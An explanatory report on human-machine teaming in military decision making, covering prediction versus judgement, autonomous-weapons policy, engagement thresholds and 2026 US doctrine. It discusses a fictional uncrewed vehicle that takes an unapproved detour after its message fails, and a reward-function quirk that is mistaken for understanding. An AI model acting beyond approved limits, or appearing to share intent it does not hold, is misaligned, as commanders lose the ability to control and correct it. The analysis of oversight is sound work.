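# Human-machine teaming in military decision making: telling machines what people want and telling people what machines found

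## The two translations in a military decision

In human-machine teaming, people and software or robots share a task and adjust to each other. In military decision making, the machine is usually a decision support system, which is software that gathers information, estimates, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Examples are a program that marks enemy vehicles on a satellite image and one that drafts three ways of resupplying a brigade and estimates how long each would take.

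Such software is useful only if two translations go right. In the first, called specification, people put their aims, limits and priorities into a form the machine can use, such as a rule, a set of numerical weights, labelled examples or a written instruction. In the second, called rendering, the machine's output reaches a person in a form they can act on, such as a symbol on a map, a ranked list, a probability or a written summary.

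The two translations rest on a distinction from economics between prediction and judgement, which Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) draw in *Artificial Intelligence in War*. Prediction means using available data to fill in missing information about the present or the future. A program that classifies a radar echo as a bomber is therefore predicting, even though the aircraft is already in the air. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be, and so what action a prediction should lead to. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word. An officer who says "in my judgement that aircraft is hostile" is, in these terms, making a prediction. She exercises judgement when she decides how much risk to the port she would accept to avoid shooting down an airliner.

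Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. This division is useful whether or not they are right that easier prediction makes judgement more valuable. They match the parts to the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) used by military writers. Data come in, prediction fills the gaps, judgement settles what is desirable, and action changes the world, which produces new data. In a real headquarters all four happen at once, with feedback between them. Specification is how people convey their judgement to the machine, and rendering is how its predictions reach them.

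### How a staff reaches a decision

All but the most junior commanders have a staff that follows a set planning routine. In the US Army, this is the seven-step military decision-making process, which Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* summarises from Army doctrine. The commander gives guidance on what the operation is for, what to avoid and how much risk is tolerable. The staff analyses the mission and develops several candidate plans, called courses of action. It then analyses and compares them, the commander selects one, and the staff turns it into an operation order.

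Most of the commander's preferences appear in two parts of that order, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement. Commander's intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired end state, and it guides subordinates when their orders don't cover the situation. It belongs to mission command, a style of command in which commanders state what is to be achieved and why, and let subordinates decide how. A platoon leader who has orders to seize a bridge, and finds it already destroyed, can go back to the intent (get the battalion across the river by dawn) and look for a ford. Rules of engagement are narrower and specify when, against whom and how force may be used. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that objectives and rules of engagement together make up what an economist would call the utility function, which ranks outcomes from better to worse, and that defining it is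 the central act of judgement in command.

Intent is already a specification, but its author writes it for people who share training, doctrine and a good deal of common sense. A rule-based program has none of these and can act only on what someone has written down.

Software now has a place at nearly every step of the routine. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, reviewed a sample of systems, most of them American, and sorted the advertised tasks into three groups:

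- Situational awareness: mapping friendly and enemy forces, spotting odd ship movements or financial transactions, summarising news coverage.
- Planning and execution: generating courses of action and attacking them for weaknesses, pairing weapons with targets, working out resupply.
- Prediction: warning of preparations for war, forecasting the outcome of a battle or the chance that a given course of action succeeds.

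The last heading uses "prediction" for forecasts only. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's wider sense most of the first group is prediction too.

Probasco and colleagues found that several companies sell a single product that fuses sensor data into a map and also supports planning or predicts results. These outputs look much alike on the screen but differ greatly in how much they deserve to be believed. The impact point of a ballistic missile follows from physics. Weather also follows from physics, and forecasters have enormous amounts of data on it, yet they can predict it reliably only about a week ahead. Predictions of an enemy commander's next move have neither physics nor that much data behind them. According to Probasco and colleagues, few tactical or operational models that are not based on physics have ever been adequately validated. No amount of data would remove all the uncertainty, just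 as ten thousand flips can show that a coin is fair without making the next flip predictable.

### One decision, from guidance to trigger

In an illustrative case, a commander has to defend a port against air attack while airliners keep using a corridor a few kilometres away. The table traces the decision from the first guidance to the night when a radar detects something.

| Step | What people put in (specification) | What comes back to people (rendering) |
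|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Purpose: keep the port working. Limit: no harm to civil traffic. Priority: fuel berths before warehouses. | Nothing yet |
| Mission analysis | Which areas, hours and aircraft types to watch | A map of forces, the normal pattern of air traffic, departures from it |
| Comparing courses of action | Criteria for a good plan, and their weights | Possible sites for the launchers, with an estimate of the raids each layout would stop |
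| Decision and order | The chosen plan, the rules of engagement, how sure the crew must be before firing | A draft of the order |
| On watch | Settings that carry the order into the air-defence software; approval or refusal of each shot | A track with its speed, its heading and a probability that it is hostile |

Preferences enter at every row, although only one step in the routine has "decision" in its name. A staff officer filling in a spreadsheet might give "raids stopped" twice the weight of "risk to airliners", which is a choice about lives. Most of these choices happen days before the track appears, and the people who make them will not be at the console. The lieutenant on watch gets their conclusions as settings, with little of the reasoning behind them.

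The lieutenant needs situation awareness from the display. The standard account, from human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels. The first is perceiving what is present, such as an aircraft at 3,000 metres with no transponder signal. The second is understanding what that means for one's own goals, in this case that the aircraft has left the civil corridor and is pointing at the fuel berths. The third is anticipating what will happen next, perhaps that in four minutes the aircraft will be close enough to release a weapon. A display can succeed at the first level and fail at the others. A screen full of accurate symbols leaves the lieutenant to work out the meaning and timing alone, and a bare recommendation to fire omits the information needed to do so.

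### Decision support and weapons that choose targets

Up to this point, a person decides whether to shoot. Probasco and colleagues limit the term "decision support" to cases where a human uses a system to make a decision. They exclude physical control, such as steering a missile in its last seconds or coordinating a swarm of drones. For weapons, the distinction depends on who selects the target.

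*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's standing directive, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. One flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but all aircraft of a given model do not. A semi-autonomous system may still find, track and identify possible targets, prioritize them, alert the operator to them and time the shot. An operator-supervised autonomous system, a category between the two, selects and engages targets itself but gives an operator the means to stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

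Two phrases from everyday debate roughly match these categories. A person is *in the loop* if they must approve each action, and *on the loop* if they monitor the system and can intervene. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, pairs the first with semi-autonomous systems and the second with operator-supervised ones, and adds that the hardware often does not determine which applies. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive indicated in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

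People must finish specifying an autonomous weapon's targets before they activate it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, because that depends on its sensors and a stored description of the target. The weapon can't take account of anything missing from that description. An operator who has to approve a proposed target has one more chance to consider information nobody wrote down, for example that the "bomber" took off from the field where the aid flights land. That chance may be worth little if the operator has only ten seconds to decide.

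US policy does not forbid weapons without a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts the common belief that it does among the myths about the Department of Defense's directive. The department requires designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons must also undergo a special senior review. The exemptions include operator-supervised systems that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, provided the targets are materiel. The port's air defences could well come close to qualifying for that exemption.

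The directive addresses both translations under other names. For specification, it requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators, and otherwise to break off or ask for more input. For rendering, it requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that shows clearly which actions fall to them and which to the system, and that gives transparent feedback on the system's status. The directive covers only weapon systems, so software that merely proposes courses of action to a headquarters seems to fall outside it. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the directive applies to newer AI agents, which would plan and carry out several steps.

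These lines are changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. In the new text, the military expects to move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. In the same story, a Pentagon official insists that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The White House has since ordered an update of the 2023 directive within 90 days, but no revised text seems to have come out by November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that, that same month, the states party to the UN convention on conventional weapons gave themselves two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

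Some planners prefer a sliding scale to categories. In a 2024 concept note, the UK government places decisions on a continuum from human-only to fully autonomous, with time, data, law, risk and trust among the factors that move a decision along it. The port's defences might sit at one point during a quiet week and at another during a raid, and someone has to specify in advance what moves them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to also specify the time, place and context in which their forces may use decision support at all.

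### The same probability, two decisions

In the port example, the air-defence software estimates the probability *p* that the track is hostile. The calculation below uses illustrative figures and ordinary expected cost.

Suppose there are only two options, to engage or to hold. Engaging goes wrong if the aircraft is harmless, which has probability 1 − *p* and costs C_wrong. Holding goes wrong if it is hostile, which has probability *p* and costs C_miss. Leave out the price of the missile and treat the two correct outcomes as free. Engaging is then the better choice when

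(1 − *p*) × C_wrong < *p* × C_miss

and rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other. If shooting down a harmless aircraft is 20 times as bad as letting a hostile one through, the threshold is 20/21, or 0.952. If it is 4 times as bad, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80.

Suppose that in both cases the same radar and software give a 0.90 probability that the track is hostile, and that a miss counts as one unit of loss. Under the first judgement, engaging has an expected loss of 0.10 × 20 = 2.0 and holding fire has an expected loss of 0.90, so the crew holds fire. Under the second, the expected loss from engaging falls to 0.10 × 4 = 0.40, which is less than 0.90, so the crew shoots.

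The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how much worse than a miss any given threshold treats a wrongful shot. A commander who says "fire at 0.90 and above" in effect treats a wrongful shot as nine times as bad as a miss, whether or not she would put it that way. Holding fire unless the software is certain would mean treating a wrongful shot as infinitely worse than a miss. The Department of Defense rules this out for its own weapons. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and adds that this does not mean never engaging.

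Real crews have more than two options, and the value of the others depends on judgement too. If a fighter could identify the aircraft for certain, sending it would be worth up to 0.90 units of delay and risk under the first judgement but only 0.40 under the second, because those are the expected losses it would remove. Two commanders with the same radar may therefore disagree about whether to send the fighter as well as about whether to fire. Some limits fall outside the formula. The law of war requires a force to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions, however high C_miss is.

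The scheme can fail in two ways even when the prediction is sound. After either failure, an investigator might find the same log entry, recording a harmless aircraft, a reading of 90% and an order to fire.

In the first, the machine uses the wrong ratio. Suppose the staff set it at 4 during a week of raids. A ceasefire follows, the airliners come back, and the commander would now set the ratio at 20, but nobody changes it. The software then recommends engaging every track between 0.80 and 0.952, all of which the commander would want to leave alone. An autonomous weapon would fire on them. With decision support, the lieutenant might notice the error, but not from the word ENGAGE alone. That word combines a prediction with a judgement, so she cannot tell whether the probability was high or the threshold low. The opposite error is also possible. If a peacetime ratio of 20 is still in place during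 a raid, the software lets through every track at 0.90, and nine in ten of those are hostile.

In the second, the costs are right and the person misreads the 0.90. The figure works in the formula only if the software is well calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the tracks it marks 0.90 turn out to be hostile, and the lieutenant knows that this is what the figure means. She may take it for certainty and fire under a ratio of 20, when she should hold. Or the "90%" on the screen may be something else, such as the software's accuracy. Suppose the software flags 90% of hostile aircraft and mistakenly flags 10% of harmless ones, and one track in ten is hostile. Of 1,000 tracks, it will flag 90 of the 100 hostile ones and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. A flagged aircraft is therefore hostile half the time, well under either threshold, but the lieutenant believes the chance is 90%. A wary operator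 can make the opposite mistake. If he privately marks a sound 0.90 down to 0.70 because the system embarrassed him last month, he will hold fire under a ratio of 4 and let the bomber through.

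## Who should decide: a person in each case, or a machine under stated intent

The commander of the port could settle the cost ratio beforehand and let the air defence software act on it, or she could have the lieutenant weigh each track as it appears. Writers on military AI disagree about which should be the norm. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect war to require fresh human judgement in case after case. Researchers in Australia led by Adam Hepworth would rather have commanders state their intent and limits and let machines work within them, as they already let human subordinates do.

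### Judgement as costly work

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument builds on an economic model in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019). The model starts from the textbook account of choice under uncertainty, in which a person chooses an action *x* without knowing the state of the world, θ. Each pair of action and state has a payoff, u(*x*, θ). A prediction is a signal about which state is likely, and the person picks the action with the highest average payoff given that signal. The textbook account assumes she already knows the payoffs. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a human being must first work out what an action is worth in each state, one state at a time, which takes time and effort. They call this work judgement.

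Agrawal and colleagues give the everyday example of a bank checking a card payment. If the bank knows the payment is fraudulent, it refuses it. If software puts the chance of fraud at 10%, the bank also needs to know what it loses by turning away an honest customer and what it loses by paying a thief. Similarly, a radiology program might give a mass in the liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being there at all, and someone must still decide how bad a needless biopsy would be compared with a missed cancer. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologist or a person further down the chain should decide that.

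The simplest form of the model has two states and two actions. The safe action always yields S. The risky action yields either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less. Before exercising judgement, the decision maker knows only that the risky action yields R with probability *v* in each state. The model assumes that the risky action's expected payoff, *v*R + (1 − *v*)r, is no greater than S, so a person who knows nothing more chooses the safe action.

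In an example with invented numbers, a patrol commander sees a column of trucks that is equally likely to belong to either of two militias. Letting the column pass is worth 0. Blocking the road is worth +10 if confronting that militia serves her mission, and −20 if it wrecks an arrangement the mission depends on. She hasn't yet thought through whether she should confront either militia, and puts the chance at 50% for each.

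- With no prediction and no judgement, blocking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 on average. She lets the column pass and gets 0.
- With a perfect prediction alone, she learns whose trucks they are but not whether she ought to stop them. Blocking still averages −5, and she still gets 0.
- With judgement alone, she knows how she feels about each militia but not which one is on the road. She blocks only if she would confront both, which happens one time in four, and averages 2.5.
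- With both, she blocks whenever the militia in front of her is one she should confront, which is half the time, and averages 5.

Perfect prediction is therefore worth nothing to her without judgement and 2.5 with it. Economists call such goods complements. Goldfarb and Lindsay give the example of bread and butter, where people want more butter when bread gets cheaper.

Suppose that thinking through one militia reduces her payoff by 3. Without the software she doesn't bother, because judgement alone can't gain her more than 2.5. The software makes thinking worthwhile, because she has to think only about the militia that is actually there, and she comes out ahead by 5 − 3 = 2. If thinking reduces her payoff by 6, she skips it with or without the software, and the perfect prediction is worthless again. Agrawal and colleagues find more generally that prediction and judgement are complements,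 under the similar condition that judgement isn't too difficult.

Agrawal and colleagues explicitly assume that only people can exercise judgement, so their model can't show whether machines ever will. They considered the assumption reasonable because, apart from rudimentary experiments in closed environments, an AI had no way of working out a human's payoffs. They wrote before capable general-purpose language models arrived, so the assumption needs fresh evidence. They also find that in complex settings, with many possible states, how better prediction affects the importance of judgement depends heavily on whether it makes automated decisions possible, so even under their assumption, better prediction doesn't always mean more work for people.

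### Data, judgement and the place for teaming

Goldfarb and Lindsay apply this reasoning to war. In their account, machines took over much of the moving and shooting, then digital sensors and networks took over much of the observing, and each time armies needed more human work elsewhere. Guided weapons, for instance, let a smaller force hit precise targets, but that force was more complex to command. They expect machine prediction to have the same effect. In their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that good data and clear judgement make prediction valuable, and warn that war may offer less of both than commerce does.

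They sort military tasks by these two ingredients:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement easy to define | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (errors in targeting) |
| Judgement difficult | Human-machine teaming (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

Logistics suits machines because peacetime bureaucracy already provides clear goals and tidy records. Clear goals are dangerous when the data are poor, because a weapon may pursue them against the wrong people. Strategy lacks both good data and agreed aims.

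Human-machine teaming suits tasks where data are plentiful and judgement is hard. An intelligence staff may have millions of reports, many with missing or misleading labels, and a change in the mission can make last month's reports irrelevant. Software can search and sort the reports, but people have to notice when the data no longer fit the question. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect guiding and auditing the software to take a lot of effort.

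The table is more useful for deciding where to start than when to change. During a declared raid with the airspace closed, the port's air defence has plentiful data and a fairly simple aim, so it belongs with logistics. When the airliners return, the radar and software are the same, but the judgement is much harder. The table also has no scale for difficulty. After an automated system fails, its critics can always say that the judgement must have been difficult, so the table needs a measure of difficulty that people can apply beforehand.

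### Who ends up deciding

Whether people can fix a judgement in advance also affects who holds power in an organisation. If they can define exactly which conditions call for which action, one judgement covers any number of cases. Suppose the port commander's staff spends 40 hours settling the cost ratio and the software applies it to 1,000 tracks. That averages 2.4 minutes of staff time per track, and the lieutenant doesn't need to think about costs. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that such savings give organisations a reason to concentrate decisions at the top, with machines carrying them out.

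The saving disappears when each case raises something new. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's example from health care, some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, which a developer could write into the software. Diabetes, depression and high blood pressure call for different treatment in different patients, so it is better to show the prediction to a doctor who can weigh the patient's needs. In a war, the person close enough to the case to make that kind of judgment may be a corporal.

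Goldfarb and Lindsay borrow the phrase "the strategic corporal" from Charles Krulak, an American general who argued that small tactical acts increasingly have political consequences, so the character of junior leaders matters more. Software extends what a junior soldier can see and hit, which makes her decisions matter even more. She would have to read the machine's predictions, assess the data behind them, and decide whether acting on them helps the mission. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that she would need the technical skill to reprogram systems when unforeseen problems arise. They warn armies not to underestimate how demanding this would be for a corporal.

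### Commanding a machine by intent

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) begin by criticizing "meaningful human control", a popular standard in debates on autonomous weapons. The standard has no agreed definition, but accounts of it usually require trained and well-informed operators, a real chance to intervene in time, reliable and predictable equipment, and clear accountability. Hepworth and colleagues object to the close supervision this implies, and think it odd to buy autonomous systems and then restrict them so that a person can watch every move. Constant supervision also needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it sacrifices the speed that armies want from the machines.

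Their alternative, meaningful human command, draws on the difference between command and control in Australian doctrine. Control there is a narrow authority over parts of what other units do, while command includes making decisions, leading and being responsible for the whole. Under their approach, a person states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine chooses a method within them. The term comes from a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, who modelled the idea on the advance directives patients write about their future care. Hepworth and colleagues tie it to mission command because officers already know how to delegate that way and military law already holds them responsible when they do.

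They explain the idea through a fictional casualty evacuation. A soldier lies unconscious beside a burning armoured vehicle and needs surgery. Enemy air defences rule out a rescue by air, and a conventional evacuation would take more soldiers out of the fight. The commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle, whose console shows three routes: one that is fast but exposed, one under trees with a moderate risk of detection, and one that is well hidden but steep and slow, and might drain the vehicle's energy.

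The commander picks the route under the trees and gives a spoken order to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure rises above normal limits, and if a change of route adds more than 5% to the travel time, it must notify the commander with a recommendation. On the way, dust makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, adding 2–3% to the travel time, and sends a short notice. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without an answer. The commander receives the notice partway through the detour and approves.

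Hepworth and colleagues use this story to revisit R. J. Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command a machine can meet.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but it can't trust her back |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence | The machine can hold a working model of the mission and its limits |
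| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Intent supplies goals and constraints for the machine to optimise |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders give the result and leave the method open |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds | The vehicle found its own way round the tree |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Machines can put numbers on risks |

Four ratings have risen since 2020, but the support for this is weak. Hepworth and colleagues cite recent advances in AI and their review of earlier work, but their example is a fictional vehicle, and they chose the outcome. The example can illustrate what success would look like if a vehicle interpreted its orders well, but it isn't evidence that a real vehicle would succeed.

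The rating for risk acceptance also combines prediction (estimating a 7% delay) with judgement (deciding that a wounded soldier can bear it), which the economic model keeps separate. In the story, a human had already made most of that judgement by comparing the three routes and their risks. The evacuation therefore starts as the kind of teaming Goldfarb and Lindsay recommend, and becomes delegation only after the commander has chosen.

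The detour is harder to classify. The order required the vehicle to notify the commander but didn't specify what to do if no answer came. The vehicle went ahead, which Hepworth and colleagues count as disciplined initiative, and a good sergeant might well have done the same. But in the story the casualty stays stable and the detour keeps the vehicle hidden, so the commander's aims don't conflict. If the soldier had started bleeding again, the quickest way to save him might have been the open road, which could have drawn fire on the rest of the unit. The order doesn't specify how much danger to the unit is acceptable to save one soldier.

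Both camps talk about pushing work down to the lowest level, but they mean different work. Hepworth and colleagues delegate execution to the machine. The vehicle steers around trees while following the commander's priorities, and it could split its task and pass parts to other machines. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, this is a form of centralisation, because one officer's judgement governs every machine and there are no longer junior leaders who might interpret it.

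### US policy in 2026

American policy has moved towards stated intent this year, although its documents still keep people involved at important points. Bloomberg's account of the revised joint targeting doctrine, which The Straits Times published as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, gives the most detail. The Pentagon approved the doctrine in April without announcing it. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes AI that initiates actions while humans monitor, and states that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

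Elsewhere they are more careful, warning against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. In an appendix on the history of automation in targeting, they write that automation is no substitute for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for compliance with the law of war, whatever tools they use. The drafters also call for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but don't provide any.

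On 5 June the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI across the defence and intelligence agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that it replaces a Biden administration memorandum and describes it as a shift from prioritising cautious governance to prioritising fast adoption. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the new memorandum also places accountability at every level of command and requires controllability, which means that people can monitor and correct what an AI system brings about. That requirement would suit either side of this debate, since someone who has delegated a task may still want to stop it.

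The memorandum also gave the 90-day order to update Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons described earlier, and requires a review every year after that. More than ten years passed between the first version, which Breaking Defense (2023) dates to November 2012, and the revision of January 2023. The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026 and no new version appears to have come out, so the 2023 text still stands. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), it requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war and the rules of engagement.

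CSIS wants the update to change the definition of an autonomous weapon. Its analysts argue that the directive should cover software that picks targets and assigns drones to them, as well as the drones themselves, because that software makes the decision that matters. Their formal definition would include software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. They also write that the directive should cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, a far broader standard that might include tools that only advise.

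On 25 June the Pentagon announced one such tool, software that continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options for battle management and targeting. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes it as built from software agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps without a prompt for each one. A commander still chooses among the options, so this is nominally human-machine teaming.

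The tool's speed strains that arrangement. If options come in seconds, a commander can face many more choices in an hour, with no more time to make them. Goldfarb and Lindsay predict this growth in demand for judgement. Somebody must also have told the software what makes an option worth showing, and if it shows her only three bad options, choosing among them gives her little control.

The Pentagon is reorganising around autonomy before it has published new rules for it. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The command is still a concept. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that officials have until October 2027 to set out a path to it, and that the Army has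 told its organisations to speed up the fielding of autonomous fires and other systems by the 2028 fiscal year.

Anthropic, an American company whose AI the Pentagon has used in operations against Iran, fell out with the department in part because it considers the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The company also wants humans to make the final decision to use force, an objection that better reliability would not resolve.

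### Can case-by-case judgement keep pace?

The best argument against leaving each decision to a person comes from the war in Ukraine. CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, and that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month. A typical strike with a single small drone takes three to six people. Most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator and become useless when jamming or terrain breaks it. CSIS's analysts conclude that people can't process the volume of data or keep up with the coming pace of combat.

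The staffing figure is weaker evidence for letting machines decide than it seems. The people on a typical strike include a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Software that flew the drone and watched the feeds would save most of that labour and leave the decision with a person. A broken link doesn't always require the machine to decide either, because the commander can pick a target before the drone loses contact and let it finish the attack alone. The argument for letting the machine decide is much stronger for a mass raid, where dozens of targets appear at once, and for a drone that has to search for targets while jamming blocks its link. Exercises can measure how much time human approval adds.

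CSIS is also inconsistent about how far the technology has come. Its analysts write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, and that Russia has come closest. But later they urge haste because, they say, Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that automation speeds war up as much as people suppose. They expect faster and more precise operations to need more coordination, and to bring more agencies and allies into contact, each with its own priorities. This may be true of a campaign without helping a crew that has 20 seconds to act. The economic model also weakens their case here, because in it people stop exercising judgement when it takes too much effort. That may happen to a tired lieutenant with 50 tracks on her screen, and the outcome then depends on whatever default she was given. A commander who foresees this would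 do better to choose the default carefully.

### Can a machine act on intent?

Commanders can state their intent briefly and leave much of it unspoken because their officers have spent years learning what they would want. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that disciplined initiative in humans depends on training, cohesion, a common culture and trust. For machines, they propose constraints and preferences that reflect the same legal, ethical and doctrinal concerns, though someone still has to write those preferences in a form the machine can use. They also propose extensive joint training so that commanders learn what each system can't do.

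Hepworth and colleagues also concede more about understanding than their table suggests. Researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, with questionnaires about how well people understand the machine. Nobody, they write, has measured, formalised or even defined the machine's understanding of the people, so it is hard to see how a commander could check that a vehicle meets the principle. In the story, the vehicle confirms its mission in a back-brief, the routine in which a subordinate repeats an order in his own words. A correct back-brief from a sergeant is reassuring partly because of everything else he knows, whereas one from a machine shows that it received the order but is little evidence of how it would handle cases the order doesn't mention.

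Good behaviour can mislead too. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant, which the soldiers take for affection, but the cause is a quirk in its reward function that gives extra weight to familiar data. Similarly, a machine that seems to understand its commander's intent in ten exercises might be following some other pattern that happened to fit all ten.

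An enemy can exploit either arrangement. Hepworth and colleagues note that it can jam the link, leaving a machine that needs human approval unable to act. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that if AI becomes good at solving one problem, the enemy will try to change the problem, for instance by feeding it false data or using methods its designers didn't foresee. Limits set in advance may then be wrong within days, and a machine out of contact will keep following them. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect disinformation and attempts to split alliances, because an army that relies on human judgement gives its enemy a reason to attack that judgement.

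The two camps agree on a good deal. Goldfarb and Lindsay are content to automate supply and administration, and Hepworth and colleagues want humans to set every mission. They disagree about tasks with plenty of data, hard judgement and little time or no radio link. Goldfarb and Lindsay would keep a person closely involved because the judgement is hard, while Hepworth and colleagues would decide beforehand what the machine should do because there is no link.

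### Evidence that would favour either view

Judging whether human review is worthwhile would require measuring the errors the reviewer corrects, the errors she introduces and the harm done by waiting for her. As a rough illustration, suppose that settings fixed in advance lead to the wrong action on 20 of 1,000 tracks, and that each wrong action does 20 units of harm. A reviewer who corrects 10 of those errors prevents 200 units of harm. In a quiet week, when waiting for her does 0.1 units of harm per track, the delay does 100 units in total and the review is worthwhile. In a raid, when waiting does 1 unit of harm per track, the delay does 1,000 units and the review is not worthwhile. If she also wrongly overturns 5 correct actions, she prevents only 100 units on balance, which equals the harm from delay in the quiet week.

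The argument for having a person decide each case would be stronger if people often departed from limits they had set themselves, for reasons that still looked sound afterwards. Researchers could test this by having commanders write their limits before an exercise and then decide each case as it arises, without seeing what the limits would have prescribed. If their decisions often differed from the limits for good reasons, that would mean the commanders couldn't set down their judgement in advance. If the differences were rare, or came mostly from fatigue and haste, the written limits would look better than the commanders' case-by-case decisions.

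The natural way to test stated intent is to repeat the fallen-tree scenario many times without a script. Human crews and machines would get the same order, lose contact at some point and meet obstacles that the order doesn't cover. The commander would then judge each choice without knowing who made it. If she approved of the machines' choices about as often as the humans', and her disapproval wasn't concentrated in cases where lives were at stake, Hepworth and colleagues would have evidence that their story can't provide. The trial would need an opposing team free to change its methods halfway through, because average results on familiar obstacles are a poor guide to how the machine would perform against an enemy who has studied it.

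A mixed arrangement, in which the machine acts alone inside its limits and requests human help outside them, works only if the machine can detect when it is in an unfamiliar situation, so that ability must also be measured. The vehicle in the story could detect when it needed help by comparing a 7% delay with a 5% limit. An air-defence program that mistakes an airliner for a bomber with high confidence detects no crossed limit, so it doesn't request help.

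## Why teams fail: poor design, or limits that design cannot remove

The air-defence program didn't show the crew what its answer about the airliner was based on, or how often it had been right about such aircraft before. Cognitive engineers, who design equipment around how people notice, think and decide at work, would call that a design fault. Critics of military AI, many of them lawyers and ethicists, doubt that a better screen would have been enough. They argue that some of what matters in a decision to use force can't be encoded, and that a person with only seconds to approve a machine's proposal approves it in name only.

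### Machines that people can't see into or steer

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has turned the engineers' view into a list of requirements. In *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) observe that developers rarely use the plentiful published advice on teaming when they build operational systems. McDermott's team reviewed the research and rewrote its advice as sentences on what the machine "shall" do, grouped under ten themes, eight of which describe the machine's behaviour.

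| Theme | What the machine has to do | An example from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Show what it is doing and how it reaches its results | Report its past performance in specific contexts |
| Predictability | Make its next actions clear | State what it can and can't do towards a goal |
| Directing attention | Point people to what matters | Warn early enough for the operator to intervene |
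| Exploring the solution space | Offer several options and help people compare them | Generate options that differ in operational terms |
| Adaptability | Cope with the unexpected | Accept informal priorities, and changes to them |
| Directability | Let people redirect, stop or override it | Let people change its default assumptions |
| Calibrated trust | Help people judge when to rely on it | Give its sources and how credible they are |
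| Common ground | Keep goals and assumptions shared across the team | Recognise when to ask for help |

The other two, information presentation and design process, cover how to format a display and how to involve users while building it.

On this account, most of the port's problems look fixable. An observable program would show the cost ratio that nobody changed after the ceasefire, with the date it was set and the name of the officer who set it, and display the probability and the threshold separately. The casualty vehicle needed an instruction for what to do when its message went unanswered, and a directable vehicle would have prompted the commander for one before it left. These changes require someone to find out before the build what the operator will need to know and change, but they don't require a more capable machine.

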